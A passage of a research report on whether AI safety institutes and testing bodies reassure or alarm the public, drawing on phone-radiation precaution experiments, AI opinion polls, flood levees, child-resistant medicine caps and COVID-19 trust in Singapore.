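Two large experiments outside that pool found even less. In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, Boehmert (also spelled Böhmert), Wiedemann and Croft (2016) tested 1,717 Australians. Simple advice, such as using a headset, did not significantly change how dangerous they thought phones were. In *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) gave similar advice to some of their 2,169 participants in Germany and Greece. Average worry did not differ significantly between those who got the advice (3.44 out of 7) and those who didn't (3.31). The advice did raise ratings of how dangerous phones would be if people took no precautions, by 0.27 standard deviations.

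Trust in the radiation authorities was also almost the same with the advice (4.42) as without it (4.44), which casts doubt on the earlier drop in trust. Researchers disagree about what a 2006 experiment by Wiedemann's group found. Barnett and colleagues cite it as evidence that precautions reduce trust, while Böhmert lists it as finding no effect. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* notes that a 2020 review called the results on trust inconsistent.

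Even where concern rises, the consequences seem limited. In *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues, 2018), 137 people sat in front of a fake Wi-Fi antenna, and those who had read precautionary advice reported no more symptoms than the others. Böhmert concludes that the rise in perceived risk is too small to have further effects. One study in the review may be an exception. In it, 54% of people whose booklet included precautions tended to change how they used their phones over the next two weeks, compared with 35% of the rest, though they may have followed the advice simply because it was easy.

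The evidence that precautions alarm people is fairly weak, and these experiments provide no good evidence that precautions reassure them either. A government that opened an AI institute mainly to calm the public could not count on it working.

### Warnings about AI

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of learning that an AI safety organization exists. The closest experiments tell people directly that AI is dangerous. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that accounts of AI as a threat to human existence made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms.

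Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran an experiment with 815 Americans. Most read neutral articles that varied in how human they made AI sound, and the wording had little or no effect on their views. But 97 people read extracts about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to nuclear weapons, and their views shifted substantially. The researchers also asked everyone how far testing can prevent harm from AI, but they did not vary whether people were told that anyone was doing this testing.

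*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The rise in the median exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad bands and the median moved from one band to the next. The mean rose by only 6 percentage points, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

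Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so they were estimating the danger without effective safety organizations, which corresponds to the starting risk in the man's calculation.

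These studies suggest that people see more risk in AI after someone tells them it is dangerous, but they don't show that people infer danger from an institute's existence. An institute is a vaguer signal than a warning and offers some protection, so any increase in concern would probably be smaller. But many people may first hear of a testing body when it publishes something alarming, so they would get the warning and the reassurance together.

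### What seems to decide which effect is stronger

If a precaution alarms people because they learn something new from it, it should have the most effect on those who had not thought about the hazard. The Harvard results fit this, and Böhmert found signs that advice about phones raised perceived risk mainly among people who are not generally anxious. But in British focus groups in 2006, people already concerned about phones tended to be uneasy about the government's precautions, while those who had paid less attention found them somewhat reassuring. On balance, the alarm from learning about an AI institute should fade as more people hear about AI's dangers from other sources, but no one has tested this.

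Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft gave some of their Australian participants an explanation of why keeping a phone away from the body greatly reduces exposure. They expected people to be calmer if they knew how well the precaution works. The explanation strengthened participants' belief in the precautions, from 4.64 to 5.06 out of 7, but they rated phones as no less dangerous when used with precautions and as more dangerous when used without, by 0.33 standard deviations. In effect, they arrived at a higher *ê* by raising their estimate of the starting risk, while their estimate of the remaining risk stayed the same.

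The explanation was also the longest of the added texts, and Boehmert and colleagues acknowledge that length alone might have had an effect. In the German and Greek experiment, a longer text about the idea of precaution also left people more worried than the basic text (3.61 against 3.31), though it did not explain how well the measures work.

A safety institute that announces it has found dozens of serious flaws in AI models could convince people both that its tests are useful and that untested models are more dangerous than they had thought. A single survey question about worry would not separate these beliefs. Researchers could instead ask people how dangerous AI would be if nobody tested it, and then how dangerous it is with current testing.

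Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues suggest that it also matters who has to act. Earlier experiments often described measures taken by authorities, while more recent ones mostly gave advice that people could follow themselves. In their experiment, such advice raised people's confidence from 4.54 to 5.08 out of 7 that they could reduce their exposure. Measures that only an authority can take may instead make people feel dependent on others' decisions. No experiment has compared the two kinds of measure directly, but if the suggestion is right, the older experiments, which found more alarm, are the better guide to AI, because ordinary users cannot test a model for themselves.

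Who gives the advice may also matter. One member of the British focus groups said of the authorities, "I'm sure they know more than they're letting on". The researchers concluded that distrust of the government can turn a precaution into a sign of danger. This is plausible, but their later postal study does not support it. Reactions to the advice had almost no correlation (−0.01) with trust in how the government handled the risks of phones. The German and Greek experiment cannot settle the matter, because its advice came from an invented agency. For AI, the example with Bayes' rule suggests that it matters what people think the sender's reasons are. A reader who thinks every AI company sets up a safety team for show has no reason to be alarmed or reassured by a new one.

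## What surveys show about trust and concern over AI

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans were worried about AI, whatever they knew about the organizations that test it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, while 11% were not concerned at all. Because the question was about what AI "could potentially" do, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". The combined 73% therefore includes people who take the possibility seriously without expecting it to happen.

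Polls that asked other questions found similar concern. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A Reuters/Ipsos poll released that month found that 73% worried AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (International Business Times 2026, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*). A poll published on 18 September found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but would rather slow development than stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*). Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 47% also chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety.

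Public concern about AI predates that month's news coverage of warnings about rogue AI agents. *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that more than half of Americans now tell the Pew Research Center they are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, a share almost unchanged since March.

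People were more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%). A safety institute can test whether a model would help an attacker, but it cannot control the attacker, so even a well-known institute might do little to reduce the more common fear.

### Whom Americans trust with AI

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% had no trust in them, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. Pew found somewhat more confidence in November, when 33% thought tech leaders would act in the public's best interests. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that this was the lowest share for any group in the survey.

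Pew's question is about motives. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) is a one-question poll about major AI companies, dated 13 November. It does not define "trustworthy", so respondents have to decide whether it means honest, competent or both.

*Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a poll that asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine executives to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had the most trust, at 35%. About three-quarters said they did not trust Dario Amodei of Anthropic, slightly more than said so about Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful about safety, but that does not seem to have won it much trust among young people. However, some respondents may have picked "don't trust" because they had never heard of Amodei.

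People trust some other overseers more than others. In early October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. The table shows its results alongside those of other polls.

| Whom Americans trust | Question | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | A lot of trust or some | 24% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
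| Tech leaders | Confidence that they act in the public's interests | 33% | Pew, November 2026 (Ludwig) |
| US government | Trust to regulate AI responsibly | 31% | Ipsos, spring 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
| US government | Trust to regulate AI effectively | 44% | Pew, spring 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
| European Union | Trust to regulate AI effectively | 43% | Pew, spring 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
| Independent experts | Among the three most trusted to regulate AI | 48% | Navigator Research, October 2026 |
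| A new federal AI agency | Same question | 33% | Navigator Research, October 2026 |
| AI companies | Same question | 21% | Navigator Research, October 2026 |
| An international organization | Same question | 21% | Navigator Research, October 2026 |

The two figures for the American government differ by 13 points, even though both come from the same spring. Ipsos asked about regulating AI responsibly and Pew about regulating it effectively, and the two firms also reached people in different ways. Small gaps between rows from different polls therefore mean very little. Within Pew's survey, Americans trusted the European Union about as much as their own government.

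Answers to questions about "the government" also reflect feelings about whoever is in office. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job with it. Even so, people seem to prefer public authority to leaving AI to companies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical schemes for governing AI. Respondents with high trust in technology companies still slightly preferred schemes that put government in charge.

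Respondents to Navigator's poll named independent experts most often, but fewer than half did so, even though each could choose three answers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is probably closest to what those people had in mind. But it depends on AI companies for access, and respondents who pictured a fully independent inspector were trusting something that does not yet exist on any scale.

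### The RAND survey

A survey by the research organization RAND seems at first to show that the public wants AI oversight but trusts nobody to provide it. RAND questioned 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025, and Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) analysed the answers in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. RAND first asked how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% gave the maximum.

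The survey then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. They could choose the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, a foreign government, no oversight or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose some form of governance, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

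Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion, because the list had no "don't know" option. It could also mean that respondents distrusted everyone listed. Some details favour the first reading. Men and people with household incomes above $50,000 were more likely to pick a partnership, and in many surveys these groups also say "don't know" less often. People who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to choose an institution, perhaps because they had thought about the subject more.

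The wording may also have contributed. "Manage and operate" describes running an AI system, not inspecting one, so a person could want strict inspectors without wanting any of the listed bodies to run the technology. The list also left out independent experts, the most popular choice in Navigator's poll, where only 17% trusted none of the options. The two polls differ too much for a strict comparison, but the RAND result seems to reflect unfamiliarity and a poor set of choices more than a settled belief that no one can be trusted.

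### Trust and optimism in other countries

Americans are unusually distrustful of their government's ability to regulate AI. The Ipsos survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States, the lowest figure. Trust was highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%). Stanford HAI also ranks Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic about AI, and respondents there were more excited than nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally more nervous and less excited. This pattern is consistent with trust in regulators reducing concern about AI, but doesn't prove that it does.

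A larger survey gives some reason to doubt that confidence in safeguards lowers concern about AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. In emerging economies, 55% thought existing laws and safeguards were sufficient, compared with 37% in advanced economies. Yet nearly the same share of people in both groups, 78% and 79%, were at least moderately concerned about AI's risks. The groups differed more over AI's benefits, which half of people in emerging economies thought outweighed the risks, compared with 38% in advanced economies.

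Trust could still have a small effect on concern despite this near-tie, because a small effect would barely change the percentages. If satisfaction with safeguards follows a bell curve, a rise from 37% to 55% satisfied is a little under half a standard deviation. If the link with trust were as weak as the one Pauer and colleagues found for other hazards (−0.16), concern would fall by about 0.07 standard deviations, or from 79% to 77%. The actual figure of 78% fits a weak link about as well as no link, but gives no sign of a strong one.

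The survey questions also differed. Ipsos measured nervousness about AI in general, while the Melbourne researchers asked how concerned people were about specific harms, such as hacking, job loss and misinformation. People who feel positive about AI in general may still be concerned when asked about particular harms. If so, people in trusting countries seem calm partly because of the questions pollsters ask.

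Results from individual countries give mixed support to the idea that trust reduces concern. People in China, Egypt, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia were among the most satisfied with safeguards and the least concerned about cybersecurity risks from AI. But the next least concerned country was Japan, where only 23% thought the safeguards were sufficient, the joint lowest share in the survey.

### What else could explain the pattern

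Emerging economies, where people are more optimistic about AI, stand out more for confidence in companies than for confidence in government. In the Melbourne survey, 84% of people in emerging economies had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's interest, compared with 64% in advanced economies. For national governments the gap was only 7 points (65% and 58%). If trust in regulators were what made countries optimistic, the gap should be larger for governments than for companies. This is an imperfect test because the question was about using AI, not regulating it, but the pattern looks more like general goodwill towards AI and everyone involved with it than trust in regulators.

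In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed the World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 countries in 2024 and 2025 whether AI is good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable answer overall and among the leading predictors in every country. Trust also predicted people's answers, but the kind of trust that did so varied by country. Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values and social position, including confidence in institutions but not views on AI. The share with a favourable view ranged only from 49% to 62% across these groups, so a person's general outlook is a fairly weak predictor of what they think of AI.

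Trust in institutions could even have opposite effects on attitudes toward AI in different places. Flanders and Nungsari describe how people might welcome AI either because they expect capable institutions to steer it or because they think their institutions are corrupt and hope machines will do better. Their data cannot show which reason applies. If both are common, a country's average trust in government is a poor guide to why its people like AI.

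Economic growth is another possible explanation, since people who expect to get richer may see a new technology mainly as an opportunity. No survey here tests this between countries, but Navigator's poll found a similar difference within the United States. Of people who were uneasy about their own finances or the national economy, 49% were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those who felt confident. News coverage could also matter. Flanders and Nungsari found that access to information was associated with views of AI in some groups but not in others, which is weak support for a general media effect.

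Some of the pattern may come from how people answer surveys. The tendency in some cultures to agree with any statement does not explain it well, because people would then agree that AI makes them nervous as readily as they agree that they trust their government. In Indonesia, 76% trusted the government, but fewer than half were nervous. Nor does this tendency easily explain why Indians were the most likely to agree that existing safeguards are sufficient (73%) and the least likely to agree that AI needs regulation (48%). A reluctance to criticize the authorities to a stranger would fit better, especially where criticism can be dangerous, and it would inflate reported trust without making anyone calmer. Online surveys in poorer countries also reach mainly young, urban and educated people, although Stanford HAI notes that the differences in the Melbourne survey remain after controlling for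 age and education.

Comparing each country with its own past avoids many of these problems, because the way people in a country answer surveys changes slowly. The Melbourne researchers surveyed 17 countries in 2022 and again two years later, and the average view of whether AI laws were adequate stayed the same. Concern about AI's risks still rose in nine of these countries, including the Netherlands, where it went from 67% to 85%. In India, 65% trusted the government to regulate AI in 2025, but nervousness had risen by 14 points in a year, more than anywhere else in the Ipsos survey. Concern can therefore grow even where trust is high or steady, though it might have grown faster without that trust.

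The comparison between countries is weak evidence that trust in overseers lowers concern, because optimism about technology and its benefits explains the pattern at least as well. The Melbourne researchers' statistical model also suggests that trust in AI and concern about its risks are largely separate. Satisfaction with safeguards and confidence in the organizations that use AI strongly predicted trust in AI systems (a coefficient of 0.62), while concern about risks barely did (−0.08). A government that persuaded people to trust AI more might therefore reduce their worry only slightly.

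### Whether people know that anyone is checking

An institution can directly reassure only the people who have heard of it. No published poll appears to have asked whether people have heard of Britain's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart or METR. In January 2025, AIPI, a group that polls Americans on AI policy, explained what the US AI Safety Institute was and did before asking respondents about it (AIPI, 2025). That makes sense if few respondents know the name, but it means their answers reflect the description they had just read.

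In the Melbourne survey, 83% of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic, which is subject to the EU's AI Act, to 49% in China. People are probably even less familiar with testing institutes that have no legal powers.

People can distrust official efforts to control AI's risks without knowing about the rules. In a survey of 1,001 Germans, 72% had never heard of the AI Act and 68% had little or no confidence in those efforts, according to The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*. At least 40% must have given both answers, since the two shares add up to 140%. These people were not judging the law on its record, so their distrust probably reflects their views of politicians or of AI in general.

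When few people have heard of a safety institute, the public as a whole could worry too much even if everyone who knows about the institute worries too little. In the notation from the first section, suppose that an institute removes 40% of the risk, that 10% of people have heard of it and believe it removes 70%, and that everyone else assumes there is no protection. Average perceived risk is then 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.93, while the actual risk is 0.6.

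The weak point in this example is its assumption about everyone else. People who can't name a single AI law may still suppose that somebody checks these products, as somebody checks medicines and aircraft. The Melbourne survey suggests that many do. About 43% of people thought that laws and safeguards were sufficient, but only 17% knew of any law or policy, so roughly a quarter or more must have felt protected by rules they could not identify. (The 43% combines answers to four questions, so this estimate is approximate.) If these people overestimate their protection, they are over-reassured, even though no actual safety body caused this.

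In countries where more people know about AI rules, more people also tend to think the rules are good enough. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI China snapshot* (2025) reports that 49% of respondents are aware of the rules and 69% are satisfied with the safeguards. The figures in KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI New Zealand snapshot* (2025) are 6% and 23%. Visible rules may reassure people, but other differences between the two countries could explain the pattern just as well. In the Melbourne survey, people who knew more about AI were also more aware of AI laws, and those with AI training were more likely to trust AI.

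Many people expect that oversight would reassure them. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that almost three-quarters of 3,513 UK residents surveyed said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The Melbourne researchers asked whether eight safeguards would make people more willing to trust an AI system. The right to keep one's data out of the system ranked highest, at 86%, and checks by an independent third party ranked lowest, though still at 74%. These answers are predictions about a hypothetical case, and the experiments on mobile phones found no good evidence that reading about precautions calms people.

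### Whether the public looks complacent

Most Americans are worried about AI, few trust the companies, and large majorities want more protection, so they do not seem complacent. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a similar split in a Gallup survey, where 80% favored keeping safety and data security rules even if progress was slower.

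Britain has a far better funded testing institute than the United States, but the British public does not seem especially reassured either. In the Ipsos survey, only 39% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the fourth-lowest share of the 30 countries. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* found that 39% of British adults saw AI as a risk to the economy, while 20% saw it as an opportunity. The testing institute's work is unlikely to have eased that worry, because its tests do not cover jobs or growth.

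People can be very concerned about AI and still be more reassured than they should be, since nobody has a good estimate of the risk that remains. National totals can also hide a complacent minority. In Quinnipiac's poll, 24% had some trust in AI company leaders and 25% were not concerned about human survival, but the totals do not show how much these two groups overlap. If they are largely the same people, trust may have made them less careful.

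One hint of growing reassurance in Europe is that the share of EU citizens who think their digital rights are well protected rose from 44% to 51% in a year, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*. Digital rights cover much more than AI, though, and better protection may have justified some of the rise.

Stated concern is also a poor measure of how much people would give up for safety. Pollsters usually present slower development as the drawback of AI rules, but in the Reuters/Ipsos poll 55% thought slower development would be a good thing and only 13% a bad one. In another Ipsos survey, which Stanford HAI cites, 58% of people worldwide thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI than to protect affected industries through regulation. Protecting industries is not the same as preventing disasters,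 but the result suggests that support for safety rules might shrink if people thought the rules would delay a cure.

RAND's respondents also valued both sides of the trade-off between oversight and American leadership in AI, with 78% rating oversight at 6 or more out of 10 and 72% giving leadership the same rating. These ratings don't show which matters more to people, but the Reuters/Ipsos poll made respondents choose. In that poll, 73% put safe and responsible development ahead of keeping the American lead, and 23% chose the lead.

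AI ranks much lower when people have to choose among issues. In October, 21% of Navigator's respondents put it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, up from 7% in December 2025. By comparison, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 41% chose healthcare. Many people who say they are concerned about human survival must still be leaving AI out of their top five. They aren't necessarily complacent, since a family that can't pay its rent has good reason to put the cost of living first, and some people may doubt that Congress would handle AI well.

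People also keep using AI despite their concerns. More than 60% of American adults told Pew in 2025 that they interacted with AI at least several times a week. Frequent users in Navigator's poll were more often hopeful (40%) than anxious (26%), while 58% of those who used AI rarely or never were anxious. Using AI may reduce anxiety, or less anxious people may be more likely to use it. Frequent users still wanted more regulation at nearly the same rate as Americans as a whole (62% compared with 66%).

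It is consistent to fear an AI catastrophe and still ask a chatbot to draft a letter, because one person's letter has no effect on the risk. How carefully people use AI tools is better evidence of complacency than whether they use them. Survey questions about concern are a poor measure of that care, since a worried worker in a hurry may check AI output less than a relaxed colleague does.

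## When feeling protected leads people to take less care

Research on floods, poisonings and epidemics gives better evidence of how much care people take, because researchers in those fields can observe precautions and count the harm.

### Building behind levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. It makes floods rarer, but people may then build more on that land because it seems safe, so a flood that gets over the levee does more damage than it would have before. Researchers call this the levee effect. The broader term "safe development paradox" also covers other measures that make dangerous land seem safe, such as insurance and building codes.

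Suppose a river has a 5% chance each year of flooding a plain and destroying all the property on it, worth £10 million. The expected loss is £500,000 a year. A levee cuts the chance to 1%, but the value of the property behind it grows to £60 million, so the expected loss rises to £600,000. The new owners may know the risk and accept it because they want to live by the river. The levee effect involves over-reassurance only if people think the levee protects them better than it does.

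*The role of risk perception in making flood risk management more effective* (Buchecker, Salvini and colleagues, 2013) describes a survey by Ludy and Kondolf of Californians living behind levees certified to protect against a 100-year flood. The residents were relatively well educated but did not know that a flood could still reach them. A flood larger than the certified limit has about a 1% chance of happening in any year, or about 26% over a 30-year mortgage.

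Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies of floods and similar hazards. They judged that 69.6% gave conclusive evidence of the levee effect or the safe development paradox, while only 5.4% found it absent or reduced. However, 42.9% of the studies measured only exposure, such as the number of people and buildings in the protected area. Fusinato and colleagues argue that exposure alone cannot confirm or refute the effect, because it leaves out what residents believe and how well they have prepared. For example, a town behind a levee might be growing because a factory opened there.

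The percentages work out to 39 studies that found the effect and 24 that measured only exposure. So between 15 and 32 of the studies that found the effect measured more than exposure, which is still a fair amount of support. But researchers probably tend to study places where they already suspect a problem, so the review is a poor guide to how common the effect is.

American building records suggest that developers sometimes avoid dangerous land. Between 2001 and 2019, they built 844,000 homes on floodplains, fewer than if they had picked sites at random, according to research described in Grist's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows*. They built fewer floodplain homes than chance would predict in more than three-quarters of the local areas studied. Louisiana and Florida accounted for most of the floodplain construction. In New Jersey, more than 120 of 500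 towns stopped building on floodplains, mainly by ordinary means such as refusing permits.

This is weaker evidence against the levee effect than it may appear, because the researchers compared building with what would be expected by chance, not with what would have happened without levees. Also, most local rules apply only to the flood zones on official maps, many of which are old and inaccurate. When Hurricane Harvey hit the Houston area in 2017, three-quarters of the damaged homes were outside those zones. If a map treats land behind a levee as safe, new houses there do not count as floodplain development. The American figures show that officials can keep people from building on land they call dangerous, but they are weaker evidence about building on land officials call safe.

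### Trust and preparation among households at risk

Seebauer and Babcicky (2017), in *Trust and the communication of flood risks*, asked residents what they think of the people who protect them, which building records do not show. They surveyed households in ten Austrian municipalities, mostly in the Alps, that had recently flooded or were at risk, and received 2,007 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 12.8%. The questions covered trust in the local government, neighbours, and the volunteers who staff the fire brigades and other emergency services.

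Households with more trust in the local government saw less flood risk to their municipality (standardized coefficient −0.41) and to their own building (−0.33). These links are stronger than the −0.16 that Pauer and colleagues found across 33 other hazards. Trusting households also relied much more on public protection (0.81) and were more prone to wishful thinking (0.37), fatalism (0.27) and denial (0.19). Yet they were only slightly less likely to take or plan their own measures, such as preparing sandbags or refitting the house (−0.06).

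People who trusted the authorities more felt much more protected but differed little in how much they prepared. The 0.81 may exaggerate the link between trust and feeling protected, because believing that the authorities will protect you is close to what trusting them means. The result for preparation has problems too, because Seebauer and Babcicky asked people what they had done or intended to do and did not inspect any houses. They also gave the highest score to measures already in place, some of which households may have taken before they formed their current opinion of the mayor.

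Some of the trusting households may have been right to see less risk. On a five-point scale, average trust in the local government was 4.09 among people who lived outside a flood risk zone and 3.61 among those inside one. It was also higher among people who had never experienced a flood (3.84) than among those who had (3.50). The statistical model included shared values and the three kinds of trust, but not where a household lived. Trust and perceived risk could therefore be linked partly because people outside flood risk zones have less to fear and fewer reasons to be angry with the local government.

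People who trusted the volunteers more showed the opposite pattern. They saw slightly more risk to the municipality (0.16) and to their own building (0.09), were less prone to denial (−0.13), and planned slightly more precautions (0.09). The volunteers were the most trusted group, with an average of 4.39.

Seebauer and Babcicky think local politicians and volunteers tell people different things. Politicians are tempted to promise voters that public works will keep them safe, while volunteers have seen floods overwhelm the emergency services and may say so. The survey did not record what either group said, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the effect of trust on people's caution depends on what the trusted group tells them.

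Perceived risk doesn't reliably predict what people do. *The Risk Perception Paradox* (Wachinger, Renn and colleagues, 2013) reviewed research on floods, earthquakes, wildfires and other natural hazards. It concluded that personal experience and trust in authorities and experts affect perceived risk the most, but that people who see a high risk may still choose not to prepare. A tenant who fears flooding, for example, cannot raise the floor of a rented flat. If fear often doesn't lead people to take precautions, feeling safer should often not lead them to take fewer, which fits the tiny coefficient for precautions in Austria.

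### The dispute over child-resistant caps

Medicine bottles provide a stricter test because officials record poisonings and deaths. In 1972 the United States began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin, and later on most prescription medicines. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), the economist Kip Viscusi found no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with these caps, and a rise in poisonings from related products without them.

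Viscusi blamed a "lulling effect", in which a technical safeguard leads people to take fewer precautions. Parents might leave the safety cap off, overestimate how well it works, or become careless even with medicines that don't have one. Only some of these responses involve a false sense of security. A parent with arthritis may leave a cap off because it is hard to open, knowing that an open bottle is dangerous.

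Other researchers found large benefits. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* used data from poison control centers and national health statistics to compare children under five before the packaging rule and two to three years after it. It estimated that the packaging had reduced cases of children swallowing baby aspirin by 45% to 55% and other aspirin by 40% to 45%.

Estimates of deaths also suggest that the caps save lives. *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, from the CPSC, the federal commission responsible for the rule, credits them with saving about 700 children since the early 1970s. The staff allowed for the general decline in accidental deaths among children and for changes in how much of each medicine people used. According to the CPSC, its chairman said more cautiously in 1993 that the caps "may have saved" that many. Gregory Rodgers later estimated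 that they cut child deaths from aspirin by 34% and from oral prescription drugs by 45%.

The findings differ partly because Viscusi counted poisonings, while Rodgers and the commission counted deaths. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a recent review, describes child-resistant containers as a way to delay a child, not a complete barrier. A child who needs several minutes to open a bottle may swallow only two tablets before an adult arrives. The caps could then prevent many deaths and far fewer poisonings. But this cannot explain why the aspirin study, which also counted cases of children swallowing medicine, found such a large drop.

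That conflict may have more to do with trends. FEE, a free-market advocacy group that takes Viscusi's side, points out that child poisonings had been falling gradually since the 1950s. A before-and-after comparison overstates the caps' effect unless researchers subtract any decline that would have happened anyway. Suppose aspirin cases were already falling by 10% a year. They would have dropped by 27% in three years without the caps, so if the actual drop was 50%, the caps reduced the remaining cases by about 31%. The earlier trend could explain the whole drop only if cases had already been falling by about 21% a year, which would not be a gradual decline.

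Correcting for trends can also go wrong, because the researcher has to guess how long the old trend would have continued. Rates often fall more slowly as they get closer to zero. If poisonings would have levelled off without the caps, someone who assumes a steady decline will underestimate how much the caps helped.

The rise in poisonings from products without caps is the most distinctive evidence for lulling, since the caps could not have protected children from those products. But if families were buying more of these products, perhaps instead of aspirin, poisonings from them would have risen even with parents as careful as before. Viscusi acknowledged that the rule's effect could not be separated from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

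The estimates of deaths already include any harm from careless parents, so they limit how large the lulling effect can have been. Suppose the caps would have cut deaths from prescription drugs by 60% if parents had stayed as careful as before. For the reduction to be only Rodgers's 45%, carelessness must have raised the remaining risk by about 38% (0.40 × 1.375 = 0.55). Nobody knows whether 60% is the right figure, and if it is 45%, there was no lulling. Some lulling is plausible, but the evidence on deaths makes it unlikely that it cancelled the benefit for the medicines with caps.

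More recent data show how adults bypass the caps. For *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues questioned 4,496 people who called five American poison centers in 2017 after a young child had got hold of pills or similar medicines. In 51.5% of the cases involving prescription medicines, someone had already taken the medicine out of its original packaging.

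The callers' reasons had little to do with feeling safe. When parents had moved their own pills to another container, they had most often done so to remember to take them (36.5%) or to make travel easier (34.3%). When the pills were loose, someone had usually dropped them, left them out by accident, or been about to take them. People may not admit to a poison center that they had stopped worrying, and the study covers only homes where something went wrong. Still, it makes sense to rule out forgetfulness and convenience before blaming a lapse on false security.

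### Why trust made people more careful during COVID-19

A levee or a cap can protect people largely without their help, but in an epidemic the authorities need people to change their behaviour and advise them on how to do it. Trust in the authorities may then make people feel safer and so less careful, but it also makes them more likely to follow the advice.

For *The paradox of trust* (2020), Wong and Jensen followed social media and held online focus groups in Singapore between January and April 2020. The government had stressed the danger of COVID-19, but many people still saw little risk and did not comply well with its measures. Wong and Jensen suggest that people trusted the government so much that they saw less need to act themselves, though they call their assessment preliminary. IPUR, the Singapore research institute where Jensen worked, says the low compliance occurred "among some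 groups".

*Government trust, perceptions of COVID-19 and behaviour change* (Lim, Lim and colleagues, 2020) had better data on the same months, from seven surveys of a group that grew to 633 people. Those who trusted the government's communications were less likely to think they had a high chance of catching the virus (an odds ratio of 0.6). At that ratio, if half of the less trusting people thought so, about 38% of the more trusting people would too.

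This lower worry did not make them less careful. People with more trust were more likely to wash their hands and, once the government had advised against large gatherings, to avoid crowded places. While the government said that masks were mainly for people who were ill, trust had no significant link with wearing one. After the prime minister announced on 4 April that everyone should wear a mask in public, people with more trust were more likely to do so (odds ratio 2.1). Trust seems to have led people to follow government advice rather than to be more cautious in general.

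Trusting people were also more likely to agree that the virus was a threat to Singapore (an odds ratio of 2.2). They seem to have believed the government both when it said the country was in danger and when it said it was protecting them.

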